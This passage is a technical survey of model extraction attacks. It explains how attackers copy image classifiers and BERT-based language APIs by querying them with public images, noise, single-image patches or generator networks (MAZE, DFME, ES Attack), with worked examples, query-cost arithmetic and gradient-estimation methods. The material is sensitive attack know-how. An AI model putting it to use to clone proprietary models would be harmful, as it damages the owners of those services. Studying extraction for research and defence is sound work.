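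Truong and colleagues queried two classifiers with MNIST images. Their copy of the CIFAR-10 classifier reached 37.2% accuracy, and their copy of the SVHN classifier reached 89.5%. With Gaussian noise, the accuracies were 10.0% and 84.1%, a wider gap. Changing the target made as much difference as changing from the best public set to the worst.

Truong and colleagues suggest that recognising digits is a simpler task for a neural network, so a copy can learn it even from random inputs. This is plausible, but it is a hypothesis they offered after seeing the results. The target's accuracy doesn't predict the difference, since the two classifiers were almost equally accurate (95.5% and 96.2%). The number of classes doesn't reliably predict how hard a classifier is to copy either. Kariyappa and colleagues used CIFAR-10 photographs to copy a road-sign classifier with 43 classes at 0.92×, while the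 ten-class clothing classifier was much harder to copy with digits.

A further control shows how easy the SVHN target is to copy. Truong and colleagues queried it with SVHN images from only five of the ten digit classes, and the copy reached 96.1%, compared with 96.3% when the queries covered all ten. They did not repeat the test on CIFAR-10, so the result may not hold for a harder target.

Poorly matched queries can fail even when the task is easy. MNIST queries worked badly for copying a FashionMNIST classifier, although most researchers would consider FashionMNIST easier than CIFAR-10. The KMNIST classifier was also difficult to copy, at 0.62×, although its images are as small and plain as those of MNIST. It is impossible to tell whether the public set or the task caused the KMNIST result without knowing what the set contained.

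### When real images do worse than noise

MNIST queries against the FashionMNIST classifier are the clearest failure in the table. The copy reached 47.3% accuracy, while one made with Ising noise reached 62.9%. Kariyappa and colleagues attribute the low score to the visual difference between digits and clothing. Their paper gives the result as 0.52× the target's accuracy in the results table, the abstract and the discussion of the results, but as 0.41× in one other place. The lower figure is probably a mistake, since it matches the score for noise against the same target in their 2020 preprint, where 37.6% is 0.41× of 91.0%.

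That preprint used uniform noise, in which every pixel value within the allowed range is equally likely and neighbouring pixels are unrelated. MNIST queries beat this noise by almost 10 points, but a year later they lost to Ising noise by almost 16. These results show that a narrow set of real images can do worse than some kinds of noise and better than others.

Another experiment gave a result similar to the Ising one. Roberts, Prabhu and McAteer (2019), in *Model Weight Theft With Just Noise Inputs*, copied a FashionMNIST classifier using images in which each pixel was independently black or white. They varied the share of white pixels from 1% to 91% across the query set, and the copy reached 75.3% accuracy, compared with 92.2% for the target. Their conditions were easier than those of Kariyappa and colleagues, because they sent 600,000 images, ten times the size of MNIST's training set,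 and assumed that the attacker knows the target's architecture.

That copy's errors were concentrated in a few classes. The target classified only 12 of the 600,000 noise images as sneakers, and the copy labelled most shoes as sandals. Roberts and colleagues had given rare classes more weight during training, but this did not solve the problem. A copy can also fail when the target's answers are more balanced. A classifier of notMNIST, a set of printed letters from A to J, assigned at least 3,950 noise images to every letter, but its copy reached only 10.5% accuracy and labelled nearly everything "e".

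Roberts and colleagues propose using the normalised accuracy of such a noise-trained copy to measure a dataset's complexity. It was 0.97× for MNIST, 0.86× for KMNIST, 0.82× for FashionMNIST and 0.12× for notMNIST. The first three values fit common experience, but the notMNIST value seems too low for complexity to explain, given that the target itself scored 88.6%. The ratio probably depends as much on how well a particular kind of noise suits the target as on the dataset's complexity.

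### Why the papers disagree about noise

A copy of an SVHN classifier made with noise queries reached 84.1% accuracy in Truong and colleagues' experiment and 51.9% in Kariyappa and colleagues'. The two results give very different impressions of how hard this target is to copy.

The kind of noise explains part of the gap. Kariyappa and colleagues used uniform noise in their preprint and Ising noise in the conference version, while the targets' accuracies and the scores for public images stayed the same. The accuracy of the SVHN copy fell from 77.7% to 51.9%. Their result with uniform noise was only about 6 points below the one that Truong and colleagues obtained with Gaussian noise. Pixels are independent in both uniform and Gaussian noise, whereas neighbouring pixels tend to match in Ising noise.

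Correlated pixels can also help. The same switch to Ising noise raised the accuracy of the copied FashionMNIST classifier from 37.6% to 62.9% and that of the copied road-sign classifier from 18.6% to 38.4%. It made no difference for CIFAR-10, where the copy did no better than guessing with either kind of noise.

Roberts and colleagues found an even larger effect on MNIST. They trained copies of the same digit classifier for ten epochs, each on 60,000 images of one type of noise. The copies reached 11.7% accuracy with uniform noise, 68.8% with Gaussian noise, 76.6% with independent black and white pixels and 98.0% with Ising noise. They suspect that Ising noise did best because its neighbouring pixels are correlated, as they are in real images. Moderate correlation gave the most accurate copies for MNIST, KMNIST and FashionMNIST, and much stronger correlation did so for notMNIST.

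But the kind of noise can't be the whole explanation for SVHN. Yuan and colleagues also used Gaussian noise with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their copies reached only 50.7% and 61.0%, more than 20 points below the copy that Truong and colleagues made. The network clearly has some effect, since moving from ResNet-18 to ResNet-34 accounts for the 10 points between those two scores. The search over temperatures probably helped Truong and colleagues as well. The scale of the inputs may also matter. Truong and colleagues attacked targets trained on normalised images, whose pixel values have roughly the same mean and variance as the noise. If a target takes values between 0 and 1, the same noise has far more contrast than any real picture.

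None of the papers varied these factors one at a time, so the size of each factor's effect is unknown. Noise is a useful baseline for comparison with public images only if the paper states which kind of noise it used. CIFAR-10 queries beat noise on SVHN by 12 points in one paper and by 41 in another, and most of the difference between those margins comes from the noise.

### What the 44.57% average measures

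*ES Attack* reports that its stronger method improves accuracy by 44.57% on average over the better of the two baselines, which was public images for all six targets. This figure is an average of relative gains. In percentage points, the average gain is about 22. For the CIFAR-10 classifier with ResNet-34, for example, accuracy was 38.6% with public images and 80.8% with the stronger method, a gain of 42 points, or 110% in relative terms. The other five relative gains are 74%, 52%, 26%, 14% and −7%.

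The only negative value is for MNIST, the one target whose public set the paper identifies. Copying the MNIST classifier with KMNIST images reached 99.0%, compared with 92.0% for synthetic images. Yuan and colleagues accept that public data works when it represents the target's task well and the attacker can get it.

The two CIFAR-10 targets contribute most of the average, and their public sets were evidently poor choices. Copies made with those sets scored 0.53× and 0.42×, much closer to Truong and colleagues' results with house numbers and handwritten digits than to results with CIFAR-100. Copies made with CIFAR-100 scored 0.89× and 0.98× in the other two papers, while those made with Yuan and colleagues' synthetic images scored 0.93× and 0.88×. If Yuan and colleagues had used CIFAR-100 as their baseline, the advantage of synthetic images on CIFAR-10 might have disappeared.

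## Why answers to unrelated images can reveal the target's behaviour

A copy trained on the target's answers to images of digits can classify clothing only if those answers also constrain how the target classifies clothing. For a linear classifier, simple algebra shows exactly when they do. For deep networks, theory gives only a loose guarantee, and most of what researchers know comes from experiments.

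### A target with two pixels

Suppose an image has just two pixels, with brightness a and b between 0 and 1, and the target has two classes, trousers and coat. Its trousers logit minus its coat logit is 2a − 3b + 1, so it answers "trousers" whenever this difference is positive. The attacker can calculate the difference from the soft label, as in Tramèr and colleagues' attack on logistic regression.

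If b = 0 in every query, the target's answers follow 2a + 1, and the copy matches them perfectly by learning the 2 and the 1. It can't learn the −3, because the slope of the loss for that weight is the copy's error multiplied by b, which is always zero. The weight therefore keeps its starting value. If that value is zero, the copy classifies every image as trousers. For a = 0.5 and b = 1, the target's logit difference is −1 (coat) and the copy's is 2 (trousers). If the test images are spread evenly over all values of a and b, the target classifies a third of them as coats, so the copy's fidelity is 67%.

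Queries can reveal the whole model without looking like clothing. The images (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) give logit differences of 1, 3 and −2, which determine all three numbers and therefore the target's answer to every possible image. But varying both pixels isn't enough if a = b in every query. The logit difference is then always 1 − a, so the attacker learns that the two weights add up to −1 but can't work out each weight.

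Queries determine a linear model's weights only along the directions they span. If we write each query as a vector of its pixel values followed by a 1 for the constant term, two models agree on every query exactly when the difference between their weights, including the constant term, is perpendicular to all of these vectors. A set of d + 1 random queries almost always spans every direction, which is why Tramèr and colleagues needed only that many.

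MNIST digits sit in the middle of the frame, so some pixels near the edge are black in every image. A linear clothing classifier may well use those pixels, since a coat or a bag can fill the frame, but querying it with digits can't reveal the weights it gives them. If the software stores black as a number other than zero, these weights affect the answers, but the attacker can't separate them from the constant term.

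Convolutional networks, the usual image classifiers, are less prone to this problem because they apply the same filters at every position, so what a copy learns in the centre also works at the edge. The copy is more likely to fail on kinds of pattern that the query images lacked than on positions they didn't cover. Digit images, for example, contain no fabric texture, which may partly explain why querying with them produced such a poor copy of the clothing classifier.

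### When outside behaviour is separate

A deep network can behave differently in different regions of the space of possible images. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* illustrates this with a classifier that takes two numbers, x and y, and separates two classes with a line. The task involves only values of x from 20 to 80, but the attacker doesn't know this and may send anything from 0 to 100. In the simplest version, the line y = αx separates the classes everywhere. The paper allows the attacker two points to find the single parameter α, and points outside the task region work as well as points inside it.

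In the second version, the border follows a different line on each side of the task region. Each new line has its own slope and intercept, so there are five parameters, and the attacker needs at least six points. Two lines on each side give nine parameters and a minimum of ten points. The border inside the task region is the same in all three versions. The attacker needs more queries only because they can't tell where the task region is, and points outside it no longer help them find the border inside.

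Real networks seem to lie between these cases. The paper estimates that a random input falls in the task region of a CIFAR-10 classifier only 0.00001% of the time. Yet Truong and colleagues used noise queries to make an 84.1% accurate copy of an SVHN classifier. If the figure for SVHN is similar, noise could only have worked because the classifier's behaviour outside the region is related to its behaviour inside. This is probably because a network processes every input with the same layers, so its answers to noise depend on many of the parameters it uses for digits. However, an owner can deliberately train a target to give misleading answers on outside images. In *When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher* (2025), a copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier trained this way reached only 10.6% accuracy.

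### A bound on disagreement

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a guarantee that also covers deep networks, though only with two classes. Take a set of models H, such as all networks with a given architecture, that contains both the target h and the copy h′. Let ε_Q(h, h′) be the share of query images on which they disagree, and ε_T(h, h′) the share of task images. Then

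|ε_Q(h, h′) − ε_T(h, h′)| ≤ ½ · d(Q, T)

The divergence d is twice the largest gap, over all pairs of models in H, between how often the two models disagree on query images and how often they disagree on task images. It therefore lies between 0 and 2.

If the copy disagrees with the target on 2% of new query images and d is 0.3, they disagree on at most 2% + 15% = 17% of task images, so fidelity is at least 83%. If d is 1.6, the limit rises to 82%, which guarantees a fidelity of only 18%, less than the 50% expected from guessing at random between two classes.

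For unrelated images, d is usually close to 2, because it depends on the worst pair of models rather than the attacker's pair. In the two-pixel example, one model could always answer "trousers" and another could do so only when b is below 0.001. They agree on every query with b = 0 but disagree on 99.9% of the test images. The bound therefore allows almost total disagreement, although the actual figure was a third.

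The same thing happens with real images whenever some network in H can tell the two datasets apart. That network and one that always gives the same class agree on nearly all images from one dataset and disagree on nearly all from the other. A network can easily tell the house numbers in SVHN from the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, so the bound guarantees almost nothing when an attacker queries an SVHN classifier with CIFAR-10 images. Yet Truong and colleagues' copy of that classifier was only 0.2 points less accurate than the target.

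The bound also does not account for how the copy was trained. Training on the target's answers tends to bring the two models closer on other kinds of images. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) tested this with two networks trained on ImageNet photographs, using edge images that neither had seen. The networks agreed on 12% of these images when the second had trained independently. When the second had learned from the first, they agreed on at least 30% with some of the methods tested, but still disagreed on most of the images.

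### Variety in the images

Distillation studies, which use networks that the researchers own, show which images work best. In *What Makes a Good Dataset for Knowledge Distillation?*, Frank and Davis (2024) trained targets on six datasets and copied each one with at most 50,000 images from various sources. The copies started from random weights. Two synthetic sources were "shaders", which are abstract pictures drawn by 1,089 short graphics programs, and "leaves", which are randomly arranged shapes in plain colours. The table shows accuracy on the target's own task, in per cent.

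| Target's task | Target | Copy, target's own images | Copy, food photographs | Copy, shaders | Copy, leaves | Copy, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.5 | 96.0 | 93.2 | 94.0 | 92.1 | 69.2 |
| EuroSAT (land use in satellite images) | 97.8 | 98.6 | 97.6 | 98.5 | 98.1 | 54.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.5 | 78.4 | 71.5 | 73.3 | 66.0 | 22.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 kinds of object) | 65.7 | 67.1 | 40.1 | 56.9 | 28.0 | 5.4 |
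| Pet breeds | 91.4 | 86.8 | 60.9 | 72.6 | 42.2 | 3.4 |
| Aircraft models | 91.3 | 89.6 | 70.5 | 69.2 | 40.7 | 1.1 |

For every target, leaves gave a better copy than noise, and shaders gave a better copy than leaves. Frank and Davis think this is because leaves have lines and corners, which noise lacks, and shaders also have texture and more variety. Photographs had no advantage from being real. Pictures of aircraft gave a CIFAR-10 copy with only 11.4% accuracy, far below noise, and pictures of pets gave 30.9%. The pet set was also small, at about 3,600 images, so its narrow subject may not be the only reason for the low accuracy.

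A single photograph can supply enough variety if it is detailed. In *The Augmented Image Prior*, Asano and Saeed (2021) cut one picture of animals into many small patches, which they rotated, sheared and recoloured. When they trained a copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier on these patches, it reached 94.1% accuracy, compared with 95.3% for a copy trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. For CIFAR-100 the figures were 73.8% and 78.1%. With a smaller network as the copy, the animal picture gave 66.1% on CIFAR-100, a Hubble telescope image 39.7% and an image of noise 19.5%. The noise image had more pixels than the animal picture, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

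But a single image can require many queries, because the target has to answer for each altered version. Asano and Saeed passed every altered patch through both the target and the copy, and they trained for 1,000 epochs in their CIFAR tests of different source images. Frank and Davis also altered and blended their images afresh during 400 epochs of training, which takes up to 20 million answers from the target for 50,000 images. When they left out both the alterations and the blending, 50,000 stored answers would have been enough, but the copy trained on shaders fell from 94.0% to 31.8%. The copy trained on CIFAR-10's own images still reached 87.3%.

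Zhu and colleagues reused the target's answer to each image for altered versions of it, which avoids querying the target again. Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021) found in *Knowledge distillation* that this kind of training levelled off at a lower accuracy than training in which both networks see the same altered image. An outside attacker can therefore vary the images without further queries, but would still have to query the target to get the millions of answers behind the best distillation results.

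### Coverage of the target's classes

Varied images are less useful if the target assigns nearly all of them to a few classes. Frank and Davis measured coverage by counting how often each class came first and dividing the entropy of these shares by its maximum:

coverage = −Σ sᵢ · log sᵢ / log k

where sᵢ is the share of images that the target puts in class i and k is the number of classes. The result is 1 if every class comes first equally often and 0 if one class always does. With ten classes and all images split evenly between two of them, it is log 2 / log 10 = 0.30.

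For the CIFAR-10 target, coverage was 0.94 for shaders but only 0.12 for the aircraft photographs, presumably because the target classified almost all of them as airplanes. Coverage helps identify very bad query sets but doesn't rank the others reliably. For example, food photographs had lower coverage than leaves (0.71 against 0.80) yet gave a slightly better copy.

Balancing the queries across the target's classes had a modest effect when tested directly. With 20,000 shader images, Frank and Davis's copy reached 90.3% accuracy when the images were balanced across classes and 88.9% when a few classes dominated. Blending pairs of images during training narrowed the gap from 1.4 points to 0.9. Missing some classes entirely seems to matter much more. In a small experiment, an MNIST classifier assigned shader images to all ten classes, and the copy trained on them reached 92.9% accuracy. The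 classifier assigned CIFAR-10 photographs to only some of the classes, and the copy trained on those reached 38.8%.

The best evidence that coverage matters comes from the aircraft photographs. Frank and Davis made small changes to them that pushed the CIFAR-10 target's answers towards and across the borders between classes, and the copy's accuracy rose from 11.4% to 88.1%. The pictures still showed aircraft, so their subject can't have been the main obstacle. However, making such changes normally uses the target's gradients, which an outside attacker cannot see. The attacker can still count the classes the target returns and notice when coverage is poor.

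Soft labels also help more when the images are unrelated. With CIFAR-10's own images, hard labels made no real difference to the copy's accuracy (96.1% against 96.0%), but with shaders they lowered it from 94.0% to 91.7%. Asano and Saeed found a much larger loss on ImageNet, where their copy reached 69.0% with soft labels and 43.8% with hard ones.

Beyer and colleagues copied a classifier of pet breeds using only photographs of food. The copy reached roughly 30% accuracy, about ten times better than guessing among 37 breeds but far below the target. ImageNet photographs worked almost as well as pictures of pets, though they sometimes needed much longer training. ImageNet includes many dog breeds, so its photographs are hardly unrelated to pets. Frank and Davis suspect that poor coverage explains the weak result with food. They also used food photographs to copy a pet classifier, but with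 different networks and training, and got 60.9%, so the result depends on more than the choice of subjects.

### Simplicity of the task and the target

The table above fits Truong and colleagues' idea that simple tasks are easier to copy. Copies made with shader images scored lower than copies made with the target's own images by 0.2 points on EuroSAT, 2.0 on CIFAR-10 and 5.1 on CIFAR-100, but by 14.2 on pet breeds and 20.4 on aircraft. This is probably because breeds and aircraft models differ in small details that abstract pictures rarely contain. The number of classes can't be the reason, as there are only 37 pet breeds but 100 classes in CIFAR-100. The difference between tasks is even larger with noise images, which gave 69.2% on CIFAR-10 but only 1.1% on aircraft, about the same as guessing.

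The target's design matters as well as its task. Frank and Davis replaced their CIFAR-10 target, a ResNet-50, with two newer networks that had been pretrained on ImageNet, ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S. Both were more accurate, at over 98%, but harder to copy with unrelated images:

| CIFAR-10 target | Copy, target's own images | Copy, food photographs | Copy, shaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 96.0% | 93.2% | 94.0% |
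| ConvNeXt-T | 97.7% | 56.4% | 87.0% |
| ViT-S | 97.5% | 72.6% | 83.3% |

Training ViT-S on shaders for three times as long added more than seven points, so part of the gap is due to slower learning. Asano and Saeed saw something similar with patches from one picture of a city. A ResNet-50 copy reached 66.2% on ImageNet when the target was a small ResNet-18, but 55.5% with another ResNet-50 as the target.

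An attacker cannot control any of this. Most of the CIFAR-10 attacks described so far used ResNet targets, and these results suggest that their scores may overstate how well they would work on newer networks.

### Shared starting weights

A copy can sometimes learn a task from outputs unrelated to it, an effect that Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025 and called subliminal learning. In their digit experiment, the target has ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The owner trains only the ten digit outputs. The copy starts from the same random weights as the target did and is trained only on noise, to match only the three extra outputs. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), it then classifies more than 50% of MNIST test digits correctly.

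In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated the experiment 100 times with a small network and 60,000 noise images per run. Accuracy averaged 55.3% and ranged from 26% to 76%. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) got 75.2% in their version, but only 9.5% when the copy started from different random weights.

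The extra outputs and the digit outputs share the network's earlier layers. Training on digits changes these layers, which also changes the extra outputs. Let δ be the change in the target's weights during its training, and let J be the matrix of slopes of the extra outputs with respect to the weights, for one noise image. If δ is small, the extra outputs of the target and the untrained copy differ by about Jδ. One training step on the squared difference then moves the copy's weights by ηJᵀJδ, where η is a small positive number. The product of this step with δ is

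δᵀ(ηJᵀJδ) = η · |Jδ|² ≥ 0

so the step never moves the copy in the opposite direction to the target's own training. If the two networks start from different weights, the gap between them mostly reflects their different starting points, and closing part of it teaches the copy nothing useful about digits.

This argument covers only a single small step, but Kitkana and Arora found that the effect persists. The copy's steps agreed with the direction that improves digit classification in 78% of cases, though the agreement was very slight. When they removed the part of each step that agreed, accuracy fell to 10.1%, the same as guessing, while the copy matched the extra outputs just as well as before. This is good evidence that the explanation is correct for small networks.

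Li and colleagues also found that noise worked better than real MNIST digits, which they attribute to noise exercising more of the network. But in ordinary distillation the target's own images usually work best, so this finding is a poor reason to prefer noise when the attacker can see the class probabilities.

An outside attacker can't know the random weights a private target started from. But if the owner started from a public pretrained network, an attacker who guesses which one can download it. Even then, the owner will usually have added a new output layer with random starting weights that the attacker doesn't have. The digit experiments don't show how much of the effect would remain in that case.

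The more ordinary benefit of pretrained weights may disappear with longer training. Beyer and colleagues found that pretrained weights added more than two points in short ImageNet runs but gave no advantage by 1,200 epochs. Asano and Saeed started their copies from random weights, as did Frank and Davis, so pretraining is not essential when the target answers enough queries.

### Copying language models with random words

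Pretraining may matter more for text. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) copied models built on BERT, a public language model that owners adapt to a task with further training. They started with the same public BERT weights and trained them on the target's answers to random sequences of words.

| Task | Queries | Target | Copy, random words | Copy, Wikipedia text |
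|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? | 67,349 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| Does one sentence follow from or contradict another? | 392,702 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% |
| Find the answer to a question in a passage | 87,599 | 90.6 F1 | 79.1 F1 | 86.1 F1 |

F1 measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one, from 0 to 100. Random words alone weren't enough for the last two tasks. For pairs of sentences, the researchers made the second sentence by replacing three words in the first. For questions, they drew words from the passage and added a question word such as "what". Without these shared words, the target would probably have treated nearly all pairs as unrelated, which is another problem of coverage.

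An attacker can meet these conditions fairly easily. BERT's weights are public, and anyone who uses the service has to know what kind of input it expects. Hard labels lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points on reviews and 0.7 on sentence pairs when the queries were Wikipedia text. The attack failed on a fourth task, answering yes-or-no questions, where training on random words did not converge. The target's answers may have contained too little information, since it was only 76.1% accurate on a task where always giving the more common answer would have scored 62.1%.

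Krishna and colleagues report that pretraining made copying easier, and their question-answering results suggest why. The copy trained on random words agreed with the target at 78.1 F1 on real questions, but at only 50.5 F1 on new random ones, even though it had trained on that kind of input. The target's answers to nonsense seem partly arbitrary, since five targets that differed only in the random seed used in training agreed at 90.4 F1 on real questions and at 41.2 F1 on random ones. A copy can't predict the arbitrary part, but it can learn the general rule for finding an answer, and its pretraining on language then helps it apply that rule to real text.

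## How generators search for disagreement and why a fixed set stops teaching

In the two-pixel example, the target's logit difference between trousers and coat is 2a − 3b + 1, but a copy trained only on images with b = 0 learns 2a + 1. The copy already matches the target on every training image, so neither longer training nor more images with b = 0 will change it. The two models still disagree on a third of the test images.

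A small change to one image exposes the error. For a = 0.5 and b = 0, both models give 2. If the attacker raises b to 0.001, the target gives 1.997 and the copy still gives 2. The gap is only 0.003, but it grows by 3 for each unit of b, so the attacker can expect to widen it by brightening the second pixel. At b = 1 the two models choose different classes. When the attacker adds this one answer to the stored answers and trains again, the only linear model that fits them all is 2a − 3b + 1, so the copy now matches the target exactly.

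The attacker still needs the old answers. If the copy trained on the new image alone, the smallest change to its three numbers that removes the error would turn it into 1.33a − 1.33b − 0.33. The new formula is right for the new image but gives 0.33 for the image with a = 0.5 and b = 0, where the target gives 2. Neural networks have the same problem, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

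### The limit of a fixed set

A fixed set of public images can correct a copy only where the copy's outputs on those images differ from the original classifier's. Once the outputs match, the set can no longer help the attacker find or correct the copy's errors on other images. Real networks rarely match every soft label exactly, so training on a fixed set usually slows down rather than stopping.

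In *ES Attack*, Yuan and colleagues object to public datasets mainly because the images are fixed, so their quality cannot improve during the attack, whereas an attacker who generates images can use each better copy of the classifier to make better queries. They also object that a suitable dataset may not exist and that an attacker can't tell which one is suitable.

How much a search for disagreement can help depends on how many errors the copy still makes. The CIFAR-10 copy that Truong and colleagues made with CIFAR-100 images was only 2 points less accurate than the target, so even a perfect search could have improved it very little. Their copy made with MNIST digits was 58 points less accurate, so there were far more errors to find.

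### A game between two networks

MAZE and DFME, the two best-known generator-based attacks, automate the search in almost the same way. The attacker draws a list of random numbers, z, and feeds it to the generator, a small network that turns it into an image, G(z). Both the target and the copy classify this image, and the attacker measures how far apart their answers are. The attacker then trains the copy to reduce the disagreement and the generator to increase it, in alternation:

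min over C, max over G: average over z of L(T(G(z)), C(G(z)))

Here T is the target, C is the copy and L is the disagreement. Training changes the copy's weights to lower the average disagreement and the generator's weights to raise it. In the two-pixel example, the generator would learn to produce images with a large b. Once the copy has learned the −3, such images no longer cause disagreement, and the generator has to produce different ones.

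The idea comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to make images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. A GAN's goal of matching a given collection of real images is fixed. MAZE and DFME have no real images, and their goal changes whenever the copy improves. This lets the attack move on to new errors, but it also causes some of the problems described below.

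### Estimating slopes through the image

Training the copy is straightforward because the attacker knows all its weights. Training the generator is harder. The attacker needs to know how the disagreement would change if the image changed, and this depends partly on the target's hidden parameters. MAZE and DFME therefore use a zeroth-order gradient estimate, which replaces the hidden slope with measurements:

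estimate = (1/m) · Σ d · [L(x + εuᵢ) − L(x)] / ε · uᵢ

In this method, called forward differences, the image x has d values, each uᵢ is a random direction of length 1, ε is a small step (0.001 in both attacks), and m is the number of directions tried.

Suppose the attacker starts from a = 0.5 and b = 0.2 in the two-pixel example and tries the direction (0.6, 0.8). The step raises b by 0.0008, so the disagreement rises from 0.6 to 0.6024, a slope of 2.4 in that direction. The estimate is 2 × 2.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.88, 3.84), while the true slope is (0, 3). The estimate correctly implies that increasing b raises the disagreement, but wrongly implies that increasing a does too. Over many random directions, such errors average out.

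The number of directions needed for a given precision grows with the number of values. A generator has millions of weights, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has only 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Kariyappa and colleagues therefore estimate how the disagreement changes with the image, and use the chain rule to work out how it changes with the generator's weights θ:

∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂x · ∂x/∂θ

Only the first factor needs queries. The second describes how the image depends on the generator's weights, and the attacker can calculate it exactly.

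Even with 3,072 values, the estimate is very rough. On a scale from 0 for no alignment with the true slope to 1 for perfect alignment, an estimate from one random direction typically scores about 1/√3072 ≈ 0.02, and one from ten directions scores about 0.06. But if the step is small enough, the estimate almost never points the wrong way, so small gains can add up over thousands of updates. Truong and colleagues tested this by reversing the estimate at random half the time. Their CIFAR-10 copy then never got above 20% accuracy, compared with 88.1% without the reversals.

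More precise slopes also help only a little. Kariyappa and colleagues gave MAZE the exact slopes, which no outside attacker could obtain. The copies' accuracy rose by an average of only 3.8% with budgets of 1.25 to 20 million queries, and hardly at all with 30 million.

The method depends on soft labels. When b rises from 0 to 0.001 in the two-pixel example, the target's probability for trousers falls from 0.8808 to 0.8805. A service that returned only the top class would answer "trousers" both times, so the estimate would contain no information about the target's slope. Beetham, Kardan and colleagues (2023), in *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing*, ran DFME with hard labels. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88.1% to 68.4%, even with the most favourable loss they tried, and on FashionMNIST from 85.2% to 48.9%. A public query set doesn't have this weakness, because the attacker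 never has to estimate the target's slopes.

### What a round costs

MAZE works in batches of 128 images. In each round it updates the generator once, which takes 11 queries per image: one for the image itself and ten for altered versions. It then updates the copy on five new batches, at one query per image. Kariyappa and colleagues give the total as

128 × (1 × 11 + 5) = 2,048 queries

Of these, 1,408 train the generator and 640 train the copy. A budget of 30 million queries pays for about 14,600 rounds.

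After the new batches, MAZE trains the copy on ten batches of stored images and answers, which requires no further queries. This step, called experience replay, counters forgetting and makes the generator less likely to produce images like its earlier ones. Kariyappa and colleagues found that it improved accuracy by 7.3% on average.

If the attacker trains the copy on n new batches for each generator update, and each update uses m directions, the share of queries that train the copy is n / (n + m + 1). With n = 5, this is 5/7, or 71%, for one direction and 5/16, or 31%, for ten. DFME normally uses one direction, so about 14.3 million of its 20 million CIFAR-10 queries train the copy directly.

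It is less clear which number of directions works best. Truong and colleagues measured how many queries DFME needed to reach 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10:

| Directions | Queries needed (millions) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.04 |
| 3 | 10.02 |
| 5 | 16.33 |
| 8 | 13.80 |
| 10 | 20.00 |

Using fewer directions took fewer queries overall, though the uneven order of the results suggests that chance played some part. Kariyappa and colleagues also got better copies with fewer directions on FashionMNIST and SVHN. But accuracy fell on CIFAR-10 when they used fewer than ten directions, and on road signs when they went from five to one. The two attacks measure disagreement differently, which may explain why their CIFAR-10 results differ.

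### Why DFME compares logits

MAZE measures disagreement with the KL divergence. Truong and colleagues replaced it with the ℓ1 loss, which compares the target's recovered logits vᵢ with the copy's logits sᵢ:

L = Σ |vᵢ − sᵢ|

Their reason is that, as the copy improves, changing the image has almost no effect on the KL divergence. When the gap between the two models is small, the KL divergence shrinks roughly with the square of the gap, while the ℓ1 loss shrinks in proportion to the gap. In the two-pixel example, raising b from 0 to 0.001 raises the ℓ1 loss from 0 to 0.003, a slope of 3, but raises the KL divergence only to about 0.0000005, a slope of about 0.0005. With the KL divergence, the generator would therefore get a signal thousands of times weaker when the remaining errors are becoming harder to find.

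The slopes with respect to the image show the same thing for real networks. For the ℓ1 loss the slope is

Σ sign(vᵢ − sᵢ) · (∂vᵢ/∂x − ∂sᵢ/∂x)

so every class counts in full, however small its gap. The slope of the KL divergence contains the same differences, but each is multiplied by the relative gap between the two probabilities, which approaches zero as the copy approaches the target. Truong and colleagues could not turn this into a rigorous proof without further assumptions. They did find that the KL slopes shrank much faster than the ℓ1 slopes during an attack. Switching from KL to ℓ1 raised their copy's accuracy from 76.7% to 88.1% on CIFAR-10, and from 84.7% to 95.2% on SVHN.

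This is strong evidence that the ℓ1 loss is better within DFME, but an attack with KL can still do well. MAZE, which uses KL, reported 89.9% on CIFAR-10 with 30 million queries, and DFME reached the same figure with that budget.

### The original scores

The table gives the results that the two papers reported for their own attacks.

| Target and its accuracy | Attack | Queries | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
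| FashionMNIST, 91.0% | MAZE | 5 million | 81.9% (0.90×) |
| SVHN, 95.3% | MAZE | 5 million | 93.9% (0.99×) |
| SVHN, 96.2% | DFME | 2 million | 95.2% (0.99×) |
| GTSRB, 97.4% | MAZE | 30 million | 88.3% (0.91×) |
| CIFAR-10, 92.3% | MAZE | 30 million | 89.9% (0.97×) |
| CIFAR-10, 95.5% | DFME | 20 million | 88.1% (0.92×) |
| CIFAR-10, 95.5% | DFME | 30 million | 89.9% (0.94×) |

The best support for the argument against fixed sets comes from FashionMNIST. There, MAZE used no real images and produced a copy almost 35 percentage points more accurate than the one trained by querying with MNIST digits. The digits had left many disagreements between the copy and the original classifier for a search to find.

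The other results are less favourable to generators. On the road signs of GTSRB, Kariyappa and colleagues got a slightly better copy with CIFAR-10 photographs (89.9%) than with MAZE. On CIFAR-10, even with 30 million queries, DFME did not match the copy Truong and colleagues made with CIFAR-100 images (93.5%). Querying with the fixed set had stopped improving that copy much, but by then it was already better than DFME's.

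The query counts for DFME also exclude the queries used to choose its settings. Truong and colleagues mention this as a limitation because their early experiments suggested that the results are sensitive to those settings. Other researchers have since obtained lower scores when they reran DFME. Truong and colleagues, in turn, could not reproduce MAZE's scores.

### Making images from the copy alone

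*ES Attack* alternates between training the copy on synthetic images labelled by the target and using the improved copy to make a new set of images. The attacker needs the target only for labels and doesn't estimate its gradients.

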